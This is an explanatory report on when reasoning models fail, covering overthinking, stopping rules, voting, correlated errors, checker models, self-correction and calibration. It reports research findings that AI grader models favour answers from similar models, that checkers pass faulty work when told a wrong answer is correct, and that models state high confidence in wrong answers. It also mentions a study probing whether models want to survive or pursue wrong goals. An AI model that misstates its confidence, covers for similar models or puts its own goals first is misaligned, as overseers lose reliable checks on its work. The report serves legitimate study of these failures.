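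| Test | Kind of question | Loss from the best point to the end |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | competition mathematics | 1.8 points |
| AIME | harder competition mathematics | 4.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 12.4 points |
| GPQA | multiple-choice science | 17.0 points |

To avoid choosing the best point in hindsight, Zhou and colleagues had a 1.5-billion-parameter model continue from the first checkpoint at which it had a right answer. They did this four times for each of 379 problems on which the model had a right answer at some checkpoint in the first 2,048 tokens, whether or not it later lost that answer. The continuations ended with a wrong answer 3.6% of the time. A perfect stopping rule would have raised the model's overall accuracy by 1.8 points, and that of a 7-billion-parameter model by 2.5. These gains are close to Guan and colleagues' figure for the same test, so the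 two studies agree more closely than their headline numbers do.

The losses were also concentrated in a small share of the problems. On 348 of the 379 problems, the model kept the right answer in all four continuations. On the 12 where the original trace had ended wrong, it kept the right answer in only 48% of new continuations, so abandoning a right answer is partly a systematic error.

### Approaches dropped too early

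A model can also produce a long trace without thinking enough about any one idea. In underthinking, a model starts on an approach that would work, drops it before finishing, and moves on to another. It might begin a proof by induction, reach an untidy expression that two more lines would simplify, write "Alternatively", and try something else. After several switches, it has used thousands of tokens without completing any approach. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, a 2025 paper by Yue Wang and colleagues, examines this behaviour in models like o1 (cited in Guan et al.).

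Underthinking looks much like overthinking, because both produce long traces and wrong answers. Metel and colleagues cite research finding that models lengthen their reasoning mainly by revising earlier work, and that "Wait" appears in proportion to trace length. Some of these revisions correct mistakes, and others abandon a sound approach. The longest traces in Gema and colleagues' logic puzzles jumped from one arrangement to another, so they may reflect underthinking as much as overthinking.

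The two faults need opposite treatment. A model that has the right answer should stop, but one that has dropped a good approach needs to go back and finish it, which it can't do if its trace is cut short.

*Know When to Stop* (2026) compared 960 reasoning traces from a 4-billion-parameter model on AIME problems and found that, among traces of similar length, the wrong ones more often recalculated the same numbers and contradicted themselves. These signs can help identify a trace that is going wrong, but the comparison doesn't show whether the repetition caused the error or followed from it.

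### Do current models still get worse?

Most of the detailed evidence comes from small open models, because researchers need the full trace to cut it short and force an answer. The leading commercial models hide their full traces, so outsiders mostly have to compare results at different effort settings. Three tests from autumn 2026 show how much the results differ. *CaveBench* (2026) uses six-step questions about physical mechanisms shown in images. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) covers words such as "this" or "here", whose meaning depends on the situation. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests whether models can choose the right sense of a word in a sentence.

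| Task | Model | Score at lowest effort tested | Score at highest effort tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical mechanisms | Sol (OpenAI) | 59.5% | 74.0% |
| Physical mechanisms | Gemini (Google) | 15.5% | 8.0% |
| Words that depend on the situation | GPT-5.2 | 15.6% | 94.2% |
| Word senses | Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.7% | 94.6% |

On the 200 physical questions, Gemini fell from 31 right answers to 16, which is probably more than chance. Sol gained overall but not on every mechanism. It rose from 4 right out of 10 to all 10 on driven pendulums, but fell from 7 to 5 on the stress patterns in a loaded material, a difference too small to mean much alone. *CaveBench* suggests that scores can fall because a model at high effort considers more details of an image without necessarily reading them correctly, and then reasons from the misreadings. That would fit the visual errors in Caldarella and colleagues'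 smaller models.

In other tests, declines tend to come near the top of the range of reasoning effort. On the test of words that depend on the situation, Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse at max effort than at high, and the scores of two Gemini 3 models also dipped at higher effort. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which tests scientific judgement in agents that run experiments, the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and the Claude 5.5 models, improved as they reasoned more, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not.

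An average improvement can hide losses on particular tasks. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) ran eight models on Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a command line. Each model failed some tasks at its highest effort setting that it had completed at its lowest. Some of these failures must be luck, since an agent with an 80% chance of completing a task at either setting will succeed at low effort and then fail at high effort 16% of the time. Only repeated runs at both settings can show whether higher effort makes an agent less reliable on a particular task.

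On most text problems, more thinking will probably help a leading 2026 model or make little difference. Harm is more plausible when the task depends on reading an image or when the prompt is full of irrelevant material. None of these newer tests repeats the counting questions that misled Opus 4, so they don't show whether its successors would still get them wrong.

### Stopping sooner

The obvious remedy is to stop a model once it has the answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) examined five open models and found that between 41% and 52% of reasoning tokens came after the model had first reached its final answer. Most of those tokens did no harm, but they still cost money to generate.

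Simple stopping rules avoid much of this extra reasoning, though they tend to lower accuracy. Caldarella and colleagues stopped their models once the answer had stayed the same for five steps in a row. This roughly halved the length of the traces, from 17.2 steps to 8.9, and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. The share of questions on which a model had the right answer and then lost it rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. A model sometimes leaves the right answer and later returns to it, so stopping it in between makes the wrong answer final.

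*When More Thinking Hurts* had more success with a rule that combined hesitant phrases, changes of answer and drops in confidence. The rule kept 97% of the best accuracy with 60% of the computation. Zhou and colleagues replayed 44 versions of published stopping rules and simple cut-offs on their smallest model, and none improved accuracy while using fewer tokens.

Stopping early helps only if the model's current answer is more likely to be right than the one it would eventually reach. Software that predicts whether a reasoning trace will end well estimates only the chance that the eventual answer is right. Suppose two traces each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in the first and a 25% chance in the second. The model should stop the first trace and continue the second.

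A rule based only on the model's current answer can go badly wrong, as an experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows. At 90 points where the model had the right answer, they inserted a sentence claiming that it had made an error and giving a wrong answer. The model was right only 32% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 94% of the time when it could continue reasoning, almost exactly as often as without the false hint.

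Other remedies change the information available to the model. Metel and colleagues let a model keep reasoning but removed most of its later thoughts from its working memory, keeping only the shortest one alongside the question and the first attempt. In two small models, this gave higher and more stable accuracy than ordinary forced continuation. In Gema and colleagues' grading task, a few worked examples corrected most of the drift towards irrelevant details. A user can supply such examples, or remove irrelevant material from a prompt, without access to the trace.

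The effort setting is the most practical control for commercial models. Since the best setting varies between models and even between kinds of question in the same test, a company would have to compare settings on examples of its own work, with several runs at each setting. The highest setting is a reasonable starting point for difficult text problems, but it isn't necessarily the most accurate just because it costs the most.

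## Can repeated runs or a second model remove the mistakes?

Even at the best effort setting, a model gets some questions wrong. A user can ask each question several times and take the most common answer, or have a second model check the first one's work. These methods are good at removing random errors, which appear in only some runs. They are much less effective against systematic errors, which a model repeats in most or all runs and other models often share.

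### When voting helps

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one 70% of the time. If it answers five times and the runs are independent, the majority is right whenever at least three runs are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

Voting raises the accuracy from 70% to 84%. On a question that the model gets right only 40% of the time, voting lowers the accuracy to 32% by the same calculation. The last column of the table shows the average for a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question.

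| Runs per question | Right 70% of the time | Right 40% of the time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 58% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% | 57% |
| 101 | over 99% | 2% | 51% |

Average accuracy rises a little and then falls as more runs are added to the vote, because a large vote nearly always returns the answer the model gives most often. On the harder questions, a mistake that appears in three out of five single runs becomes the result of almost every large vote.

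Voting works better on questions with many possible answers, where the right one only has to be more common than any single wrong one. If a model gets a sum right 40% of the time and its mistakes are spread evenly over six other numbers, a vote over enough runs will pick the right answer. But if the other 60% of runs all give the same wrong number, a vote over more runs will still pick that number. The vote that solved the million-step Tower of Hanoi also relied on the right answer being more common than any single wrong one.

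Majority voting also requires software that can detect when two answers agree. Five runs will produce five differently worded board memos, with no majority among them. An agent that emails a customer in one run can't take the email back if the other four runs end without sending it.

### How much of the error is random?

Statisticians separate the two kinds of error into bias and variance. Score each run 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model is right with probability p, its average squared distance from a perfect score is 1 − p, which splits into two parts:

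1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p).

The squared bias, (1 − p)², measures how far the model's average score is from 1. The variance, p(1 − p), measures how much individual runs differ from that average. At p = 0.7, the squared bias is 0.09 and the variance is 0.21, so variance makes up 70% of the total error of 0.30. At p = 0.1, variance makes up 10%, and if the model is always wrong, the error is all bias.

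If a model has an 80% chance of solving each question on a test, 80% of its error is variance, whereas a model that always solves the same 80% of the questions has no variance in its error.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured the share of total error due to variance in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all from 2025. They wanted to know whether advanced AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting erratically, like a "hot mess". Their tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairing software (SWE-bench), and answering questions about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it wants to survive. They generally ran each task at least 30 times.

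The leading models gave a probability for each option on the multiple-choice questions. Hägele and colleagues compared these sets of probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set is from another. Bias is the divergence between the right answer and the model's average prediction, and variance is the average divergence between that prediction and the individual runs. A version based on squared error gave similar results. For software repairs, they recorded which tests each run's code passed.

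Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them and found that variance made up a growing share of the error as the reasoning got longer. They conclude that failures tend to be mostly random on difficult problems that need extended reasoning, and they call this their most robust finding.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer attempts, although accuracy was about the same. But when the researchers set a larger thinking budget, that share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long trace is a sign that another run might give a different answer, but there is little evidence that making a model think longer makes this more likely.

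The share of error due to variance did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also averaged o4-mini's predictions over as many as 32 runs. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs and the bias stayed the same, as expected from theory.

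### Objections to the "hot mess" reading

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM argues that variance's share of the error is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. By that measure, a model with almost no bias and slightly more variance is highly incoherent even though it hardly ever fails, and a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent. He thinks the paper's results support the claim that the share rises with task length, but are mixed on model size and lean towards a smaller share in larger models.

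In a reply on their behalf, the researchers accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, answered that having a model with so little bias would still be a much better position to be in.

This argument is mostly about future AI systems that might have goals of their own. The share of random error, whatever it is called, is useful to someone deciding whether to run a model five times.

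A second LessWrong post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, suggests that the effect of length may come from the questions. A long argument can make more answer options look plausible than a short one can, so long attempts would vary more no matter which model wrote them. If so, we can learn less about the models from the results, but a long trace would still be a warning sign for the user.

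The finding may also be consistent with the repeated runs on METR's tasks, even though 83% of the sets of runs had the same result every time. A set in which every run succeeds contains no errors, so it doesn't affect the share of error that comes from variance. The experiments also differ in what changes between runs. On the multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues put different worked examples in the prompt each time. A mistake caused by one set of examples would therefore count as random, but a company that always sent the prompt containing those examples would see it in every run.

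### Right answers that hardly ever appear

Taking a vote across repeated runs finds the right answer only if the model gives it often, whereas a checker who can recognise the right answer needs it to appear just once. Repeated runs may therefore help much more with a good checker than with a vote, but this depends on what reinforcement learning does to rare right answers, which is part of the dispute over whether it teaches models new solutions or only makes existing ones more likely.

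Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that original models overtake their trained versions when both get enough attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, since the researchers found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 grade-school problems that an original model solved only rarely.

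Experiments from autumn 2026 also suggest that training mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved each of the 29 at least once in 64 attempts.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) combined an original model with its trained version. The original wrote the text except where the two models preferred different next tokens. At those positions, about 4% of the total, the software used the trained model's choice. On 120 AIME problems, the original model was right 10.0% of the time, the trained model 19.3% and the combination 18.4%. Just making the original begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised its accuracy to 13.2%. With 256 attempts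 per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so training seems to have reduced the variety of the model's answers.

Changing 4% of the tokens can have a large effect, because each borrowed token affects everything that follows. The combined model's responses were nearly twice as long as the original's.

On the other side, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the limit comes from how developers usually train models. If every attempt at a problem fails, the training algorithm has no successful trace to reinforce, so the model learns nothing from problems slightly too hard for it. Outside structure, such as a suitable curriculum of problems, could get it past this point. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites work in which models learned strategies that the original models lacked after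 long training with periodic resets.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved. The disagreement may partly be about definitions, because a model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so "absent from the original model" means absent from a certain number of attempts. The experiments described here also used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to the largest models.

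Which side is right hardly matters to someone who relies on voting. If training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 5% to 60%, a vote that used to fail will usually succeed, whether or not the solution is new. The dispute matters more to someone with a reliable checker. A solution that appears in 2% of attempts will almost certainly turn up in 256 attempts, but a checker can't find it if training stops the model from producing it.

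### Different models, same wrong answers

Polling models from several companies may not correct a mistake that one model keeps making. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote of 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The vote got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

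The vote gave weak models as much influence as the best one, but that alone is unlikely to explain the result. Even 15 models that were each right 70% of the time would have reached 95% by voting if their errors had been independent. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the models collectively "know" the answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since 15 random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 99% of the time.

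Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions on one public leaderboard and of 349 models to about 12,000 questions on another. When two models on the first leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

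Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They corrected for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more often than that, and 1 means they always agree. Similarity rose with accuracy, although the researchers compared only models from different developers.

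Faulty answer keys could account for part of this trend. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions has 30 wrong keys. Those keys could account for at most 7.5% of the apparent errors of a model marked wrong on 400 questions, but up to 30% for a model marked wrong on 100. On the 30 questions, two good models would both be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. The same doubt applies to *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), which found 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong, sometimes with the same answer. But Goel and colleagues saw the trend within individual subject categories as well as overall, so a few badly keyed subjects are unlikely to explain it.

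These models are now old, but the leading models of 2026 also often gave the same wrong answers on FrontierMat.

Shared errors also affect models that grade other models, because a grader is likely to accept a mistake it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. In Goel and colleagues' tests, the grader Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate. All nine graders favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

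### A second model as checker

A checker that reads the reasoning has more evidence than one that sees only the answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested how much this helps. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam in numbered steps. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had the right answer but contained a false step.

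Eight models then checked the solutions, both with and without access to the right answer. Yeadon and colleagues scored each checker by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions it flags and the share of sound solutions it passes. Guessing would score 0.5. The checkers averaged 0.637 without the answer and 0.796 with it.

This large apparent improvement in checking came mostly from comparing answers. When the models had the right answer, they flagged 30 percentage points more of the solutions with a wrong one. They showed no sign of improvement on the 24 solutions with a right answer but a false step, where they had to find the fault in the reasoning. The share they flagged there fell by 8 points, with a confidence interval from −20 to +3.

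A simple program that ignores the reasoning and flags every wrong answer would catch 83 of the 107 faulty solutions and raise no false alarms. Its balanced accuracy would be

(83/107 + 1) / 2 ≈ 0.888,

which is higher than the models' average, although it would miss all 24 of the other faulty solutions.

In another experiment, the researchers gave seven of the checkers a wrong answer and told them it was correct. When a solution ended in that same wrong answer, the checkers flagged it 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. They passed 55% of the solutions in which they had previously found the exact false step. When the supplied answer contradicted a sound solution, they flagged the solution 58 points more often, and usually blamed a correct step in the middle.

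This matters in practice because real answer keys contain errors. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 of the exam's physics questions closely and found 16 with faulty reference answers. A company that gives its checker last year's accounts as a reference runs a similar risk if those accounts contain a mistake.

### How much a checker removes

The checkers' abilities varied widely. The table shows how well five of them did without being given the right answer. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the share of solutions passed by each checker that would still be faulty. Before any checking, 45% of the solutions were faulty.

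| Checker | Faulty solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged | Faulty share of what it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 4% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 18% | 19% |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 16% | 36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 62% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97% | 92% | 23% |

Fable 5 removed most of the faulty solutions and few of the sound ones, but nearly a fifth of the solutions it passed were still faulty. DeepSeek V4 Flash caught almost every faulty solution, but only because it passed just 13 of the 237 solutions.

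A user could reject every solution that either Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro flags. About 6% of the faulty solutions would get past both models if their misses were independent, and 23% would if Fable 5 also missed everything that Gemini missed. The 6% figure is probably too optimistic, because models often share errors. If the two models' false alarms were independent, the user would also have to discard or recheck about 21% of the sound solutions.

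Some of the checkers' apparent mistakes may come from the labels. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, and two AI models separately debated all of them. On the solutions they had in common, the physicists and the models agreed 79% of the time on whether there was an error. When both named the first false step, they chose the same one only 51% of the time. If experts and strong models disagree this often, no checker could have matched the labels perfectly.

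### Right answers with false steps

Among the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step, but most of these 24 were probably not right by luck. In eight, the error was in a line of reasoning that the model later repaired or that was only exploratory. In seven, it was in a side remark, and in another seven, it was an arithmetic or algebraic slip too small to change the result.

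The argument failed to support the answer in only two cases. Part of one question asked whether the resonance frequency of a violin's bridge goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model argued that the amplitude falls and answered "down". The frequency does go down, but the reason is that the mute adds mass. In the other case, the model had to count how many values in a set were below 14. It wrongly assumed that two of them were equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

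Most of these errors are harmless to a person who needs only the answer. They matter more when someone reuses the reasoning. An engineer who treated the violin explanation as a general rule about amplitude and frequency could get the next case wrong.

### Proofs graded by people

A proof has no separate final answer to compare across runs, and one false step can invalidate the whole argument. In March 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had experts grade models' proofs for the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the points, and every other model earned less than 5%. Models of that generation were already doing well in competitions that ask only for a final number, so those scores had overstated how well they could construct an argument.

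Those results are now out of date. In June 2026, the four systems in the First Proof project solved all but three of its research problems between them. But a person who receives four proofs still has to work out which, if any, are sound.

Graders also need a rule for what counts as an error. Yeadon and colleagues asked for the first false step. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of step-by-step checking on open-ended mathematics, also marks every later step that depends on an error as wrong. A checker that finds the original error but accepts the steps built on it would do well under the first rule and badly under the second, so scores from the two tests are not comparable.

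### Exact checkers

A proof assistant such as Lean avoids most of these difficulties because it accepts a step in a formal proof only if the step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It rejects a false step no matter how plausible the step looks or how many models would accept it.

Repeated attempts are much more valuable with such a checker. If a model solves a problem on 40% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts is right is

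1 − 0.6^5 ≈ 92%,

and the proof assistant will identify it. On a two-option question with the same success rate, a vote among five runs would be right only 32% of the time.

A model used as a checker loses much of this advantage on hard problems, because there are so many wrong attempts for it to catch. Without the right answer, Fable 5 flagged about 83% of the physics solutions that had a wrong answer and passed 96% of the sound ones. Suppose another model solves a problem on only 10% of its attempts, and the user keeps trying until Fable 5 passes one. If the same rates apply, the chance that this solution is right is

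(0.1 × 0.96) / (0.1 × 0.96 + 0.9 × 0.17) ≈ 39%.

With a proof assistant, it would be essentially certain that the accepted proof was valid.

However, a proof assistant can't check whether the formal statement matches what the user meant. If a model adds the familiar boat rule to the altered river puzzle, the proof assistant will confirm that seven crossings are needed. Somebody still has to read the statement, though it is usually much shorter than the proof.

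Most work also has no complete formal specification. A program can check that a hospital rota gives every nurse enough rest, but not whether the two people on the night shift work well together. Software tests check only the cases that someone has thought to include. A program can confirm the arithmetic in an estimate of what a new tax would raise, but someone still has to judge whether the assumptions about taxpayers' behaviour are reasonable.

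## Can a model tell when it is wrong?

When there is no exact way to check an answer, a model that could detect its own mistakes could correct them, or at least flag doubtful answers for a person to review first. Reasoning models catch some slips that older models missed, and their stated confidence is somewhat informative about whether they are right. But they still express high confidence in many of their wrong answers.

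### Asking for a second look

The simplest way to have a model correct itself is to ask it to. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again with the review in the prompt. None of the models had reasoning training. On 200 grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

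A review has to be very selective to help a model that is already accurate. Suppose a model is right with probability a, and the review spoils a share b of its right answers and repairs a share f of its wrong ones. Its new accuracy is

a − ab + (1 − a)f.

When a model is already right 95% of the time, reviewing its answers helps only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than 19 times the share of right answers it spoils. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 spoiled right answers more often than it corrected wrong ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. The request may also have misled the models, since asking them to look for problems implies that there are some. Llama-2's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 62.0% to between 43.5% and 58.0% after one round of review, depending on how the researchers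 worded the request.

Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction, but their software checked answers against the answer key and stopped the process as soon as the model was right. This way, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Random guessing would have done nearly as well. Each question has five options, so replacing a wrong answer with up to two random guesses from the remaining four would fix half of the mistakes and raise the score to about 88%.

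### The same error in someone else's message

A model that leaves a mistake in place may lack the knowledge to recognise it, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one condition, the user's message contains the error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the software writes the error into the model's own response and lets the model continue from there. Tsui then compared how often the model reached the right answer:

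blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error).

The models tested corrected errors more often when the errors came from a user than when the same errors were in their own text, so they had the knowledge to correct many of the errors they let stand. A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its correction rate between the two cases. For example, a model that corrects 80% of the user's errors but only 20% of the same errors in its own text has a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% for 14 open models without reasoning training, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

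Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In the ordinary fine-tuning sets he examined, the typical example contains no word such as "Wait" or "Hold on" to introduce a correction, because people who write example answers write polished ones. Traces from reasoning models are full of such words. When Tsui trained a small Llama model further on 5,306 of these traces, most of them on subjects other than mathematics, its blind spot shrank by 76%, even though the test problems were mostly mathematical.

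Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some recovered from their own errors slightly more often than from the user's. Much of this advantage was available without any training. DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer 57% of the time after an error in its own text, and 90% when the software added "Wait" after the error. R1, its reasoning version, reached the right answer 91% of the time. The improvement was uneven in smaller models. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces still had a blind spot of 49% on the simplest questions.

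Every item in these tests contains an error, so a model that treated every item as wrong would do well. The results therefore don't show how often the word "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer, as some models did when researchers forced them to keep thinking.

The errors were also planted. Tsui separately collected mistakes that models had made on their own and failed to correct. When Tsui presented these as the user's mistakes, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model has the knowledge to catch. If a user pastes a model's answer into a new conversation and asks the same model to check it, the model may catch no more than about one mistake in ten.

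This helps reconcile Tsui's results with the finding, in the survey by Hu and colleagues, that reasoning models rarely change their final answer when they re-examine their work. A model that can do the arithmetic can easily recognise a planted arithmetic slip. The mistakes that remain in a reasoning model's final answer are the ones its own checking missed, and they will more often come from a misread picture or a missing fact.

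### What a confidence figure is good for

A model that can't correct an answer may still be able to flag it as doubtful. Users can ask for a percentage confidence with each answer, and researchers evaluate these percentages in two ways.

The first is calibration. A model is perfectly calibrated if 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. To measure how far a model falls short, researchers group its answers by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

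sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives 95% confidence to five answers, of which four are right, 75% to three answers, of which two are right, and 55% to two answers, of which one is right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15, 8.3 and 5 points, so the calibration error is

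0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 8.3 + 0.2 × 5 ≈ 11 points.

The second measure matters more to a user who wants to act only on the confident answers. Coverage is the share of questions that the user lets the model answer, and a curve shows the error rate at each level of coverage. If the user keeps only the five answers at 95%, coverage is 50% and the error rate is 20%. Adding the answers at 75% raises coverage to 80% and the error rate to 25%, and keeping all ten answers raises the error rate to 30%. No threshold brings the error rate below 20%, because one of the three mistakes is among the answers at 95%.

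A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The table adds two models that also get seven of the ten questions right. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Researchers call this AUROC, and a model whose confidence carries no information about which answers are right scores 0.5.

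| Confidence stated | Calibration error | Error rate on the five most confident answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 75% or 55%, as above | 11 points | 20% | 0.64 |
| 70% every time | 0 points | 30% on average | 0.5 |
| 95% when right, 85% when wrong | 29 points | 0% | 1 |

The model that always states 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its figures can't help anyone find the three mistakes. The last model is badly overconfident about its mistakes, yet a user who ignored every answer given with less than 90% confidence would avoid them all. The user would first need to find that threshold by testing the model on questions with known answers.

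### Does thinking make confidence more accurate?

Two studies from spring 2025 seem to disagree about this. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six open reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same foundations, using six sets of questions. The reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration in 33 of the 36 comparisons. (The count may be slightly off, because the paper's tables print identical figures for two of the six models.)

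Higher accuracy does not fully explain the improvement in calibration. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5 had an accuracy of 71.8% and a calibration error of 12.9 points. R1-Distill-Qwen, a reasoning model built on the same foundation, had an accuracy of 72.7% and a calibration error of only 4.2 points. However, its confidence scores were hardly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC, which rose only from 0.769 to 0.782. Other pairs of models showed larger gains in AUROC.

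Yoon and colleagues also edited the traces to find out which parts of the reasoning affected calibration. When they removed the alternatives and dead ends and left only the steps that led directly to the answer, the calibration error on TriviaQA rose from 4.2 to 16.1 points. Removing the passage in which the model discussed its confidence raised the error only to 6.3. A plausible reason is that when the model seriously considers a rival answer, the trace contains evidence that the question is hard, which the model can use when it states its confidence as a percentage.

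Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 and found them overconfident, often stating more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. They also ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with low, medium and high amounts of reasoning. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, high rather than low reasoning raised average accuracy by 10.8 points and cut calibration error by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it raised accuracy only a little and calibration error much more.

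The researchers then looked only at questions that the models got wrong at every level of reasoning. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the calibration error equals the models' average confidence in their wrong answers. Going from low to high reasoning raised that confidence by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Yoon and colleagues compared models that reason at length with models that don't, while Mei and colleagues compared different amounts of reasoning in the same model. When Yoon and colleagues forced their reasoning models to think longer, calibration did not reliably improve either. Together, the results suggest that extra thinking makes a model's confidence more accurate when it helps the model find the answer. If the model lacks a fact it needs, its confidence can rise even though its answers don't become more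 accurate.

Mei and colleagues also gave a fresh copy of each model the first copy's reasoning and asked how likely the answer was to be right. A neutral request slightly increased the average calibration error, while an explicit instruction to find flaws reduced it, especially on SimpleQA. But the improvement came from o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, while Claude became more overconfident, so a prompt that makes one model suitably cautious may not do the same for another.

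### Fewer answers and fewer errors

The evidence on newer models is mostly about how often they decline to answer, rather than the confidence percentages they state. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released FACTS, a set of factual accuracy tests, one of which asks models to answer hard questions from memory. According to The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*, o3 declined 1.9% of these questions and was right on 58.2% of those it attempted. GPT-5 declined 13.3% and was right on 64.3% of those it attempted. These figures imply the following results per 100 questions.

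| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57 | 41 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 56 | 31 | 13 |

GPT-5 gave ten fewer wrong answers than o3 and only one fewer correct answer, which is a good tradeoff for most purposes. It still got more than a third of its attempts wrong, although DeepMind had selected the questions because simpler models failed them.

A model can answer more questions correctly than its rivals and still be bad at declining to answer when it should. Gemini 3 Pro came first on FACTS and on a similar test, the Omniscience Index. But when it did not have the right answer on the Omniscience Index, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time instead of declining to answer.

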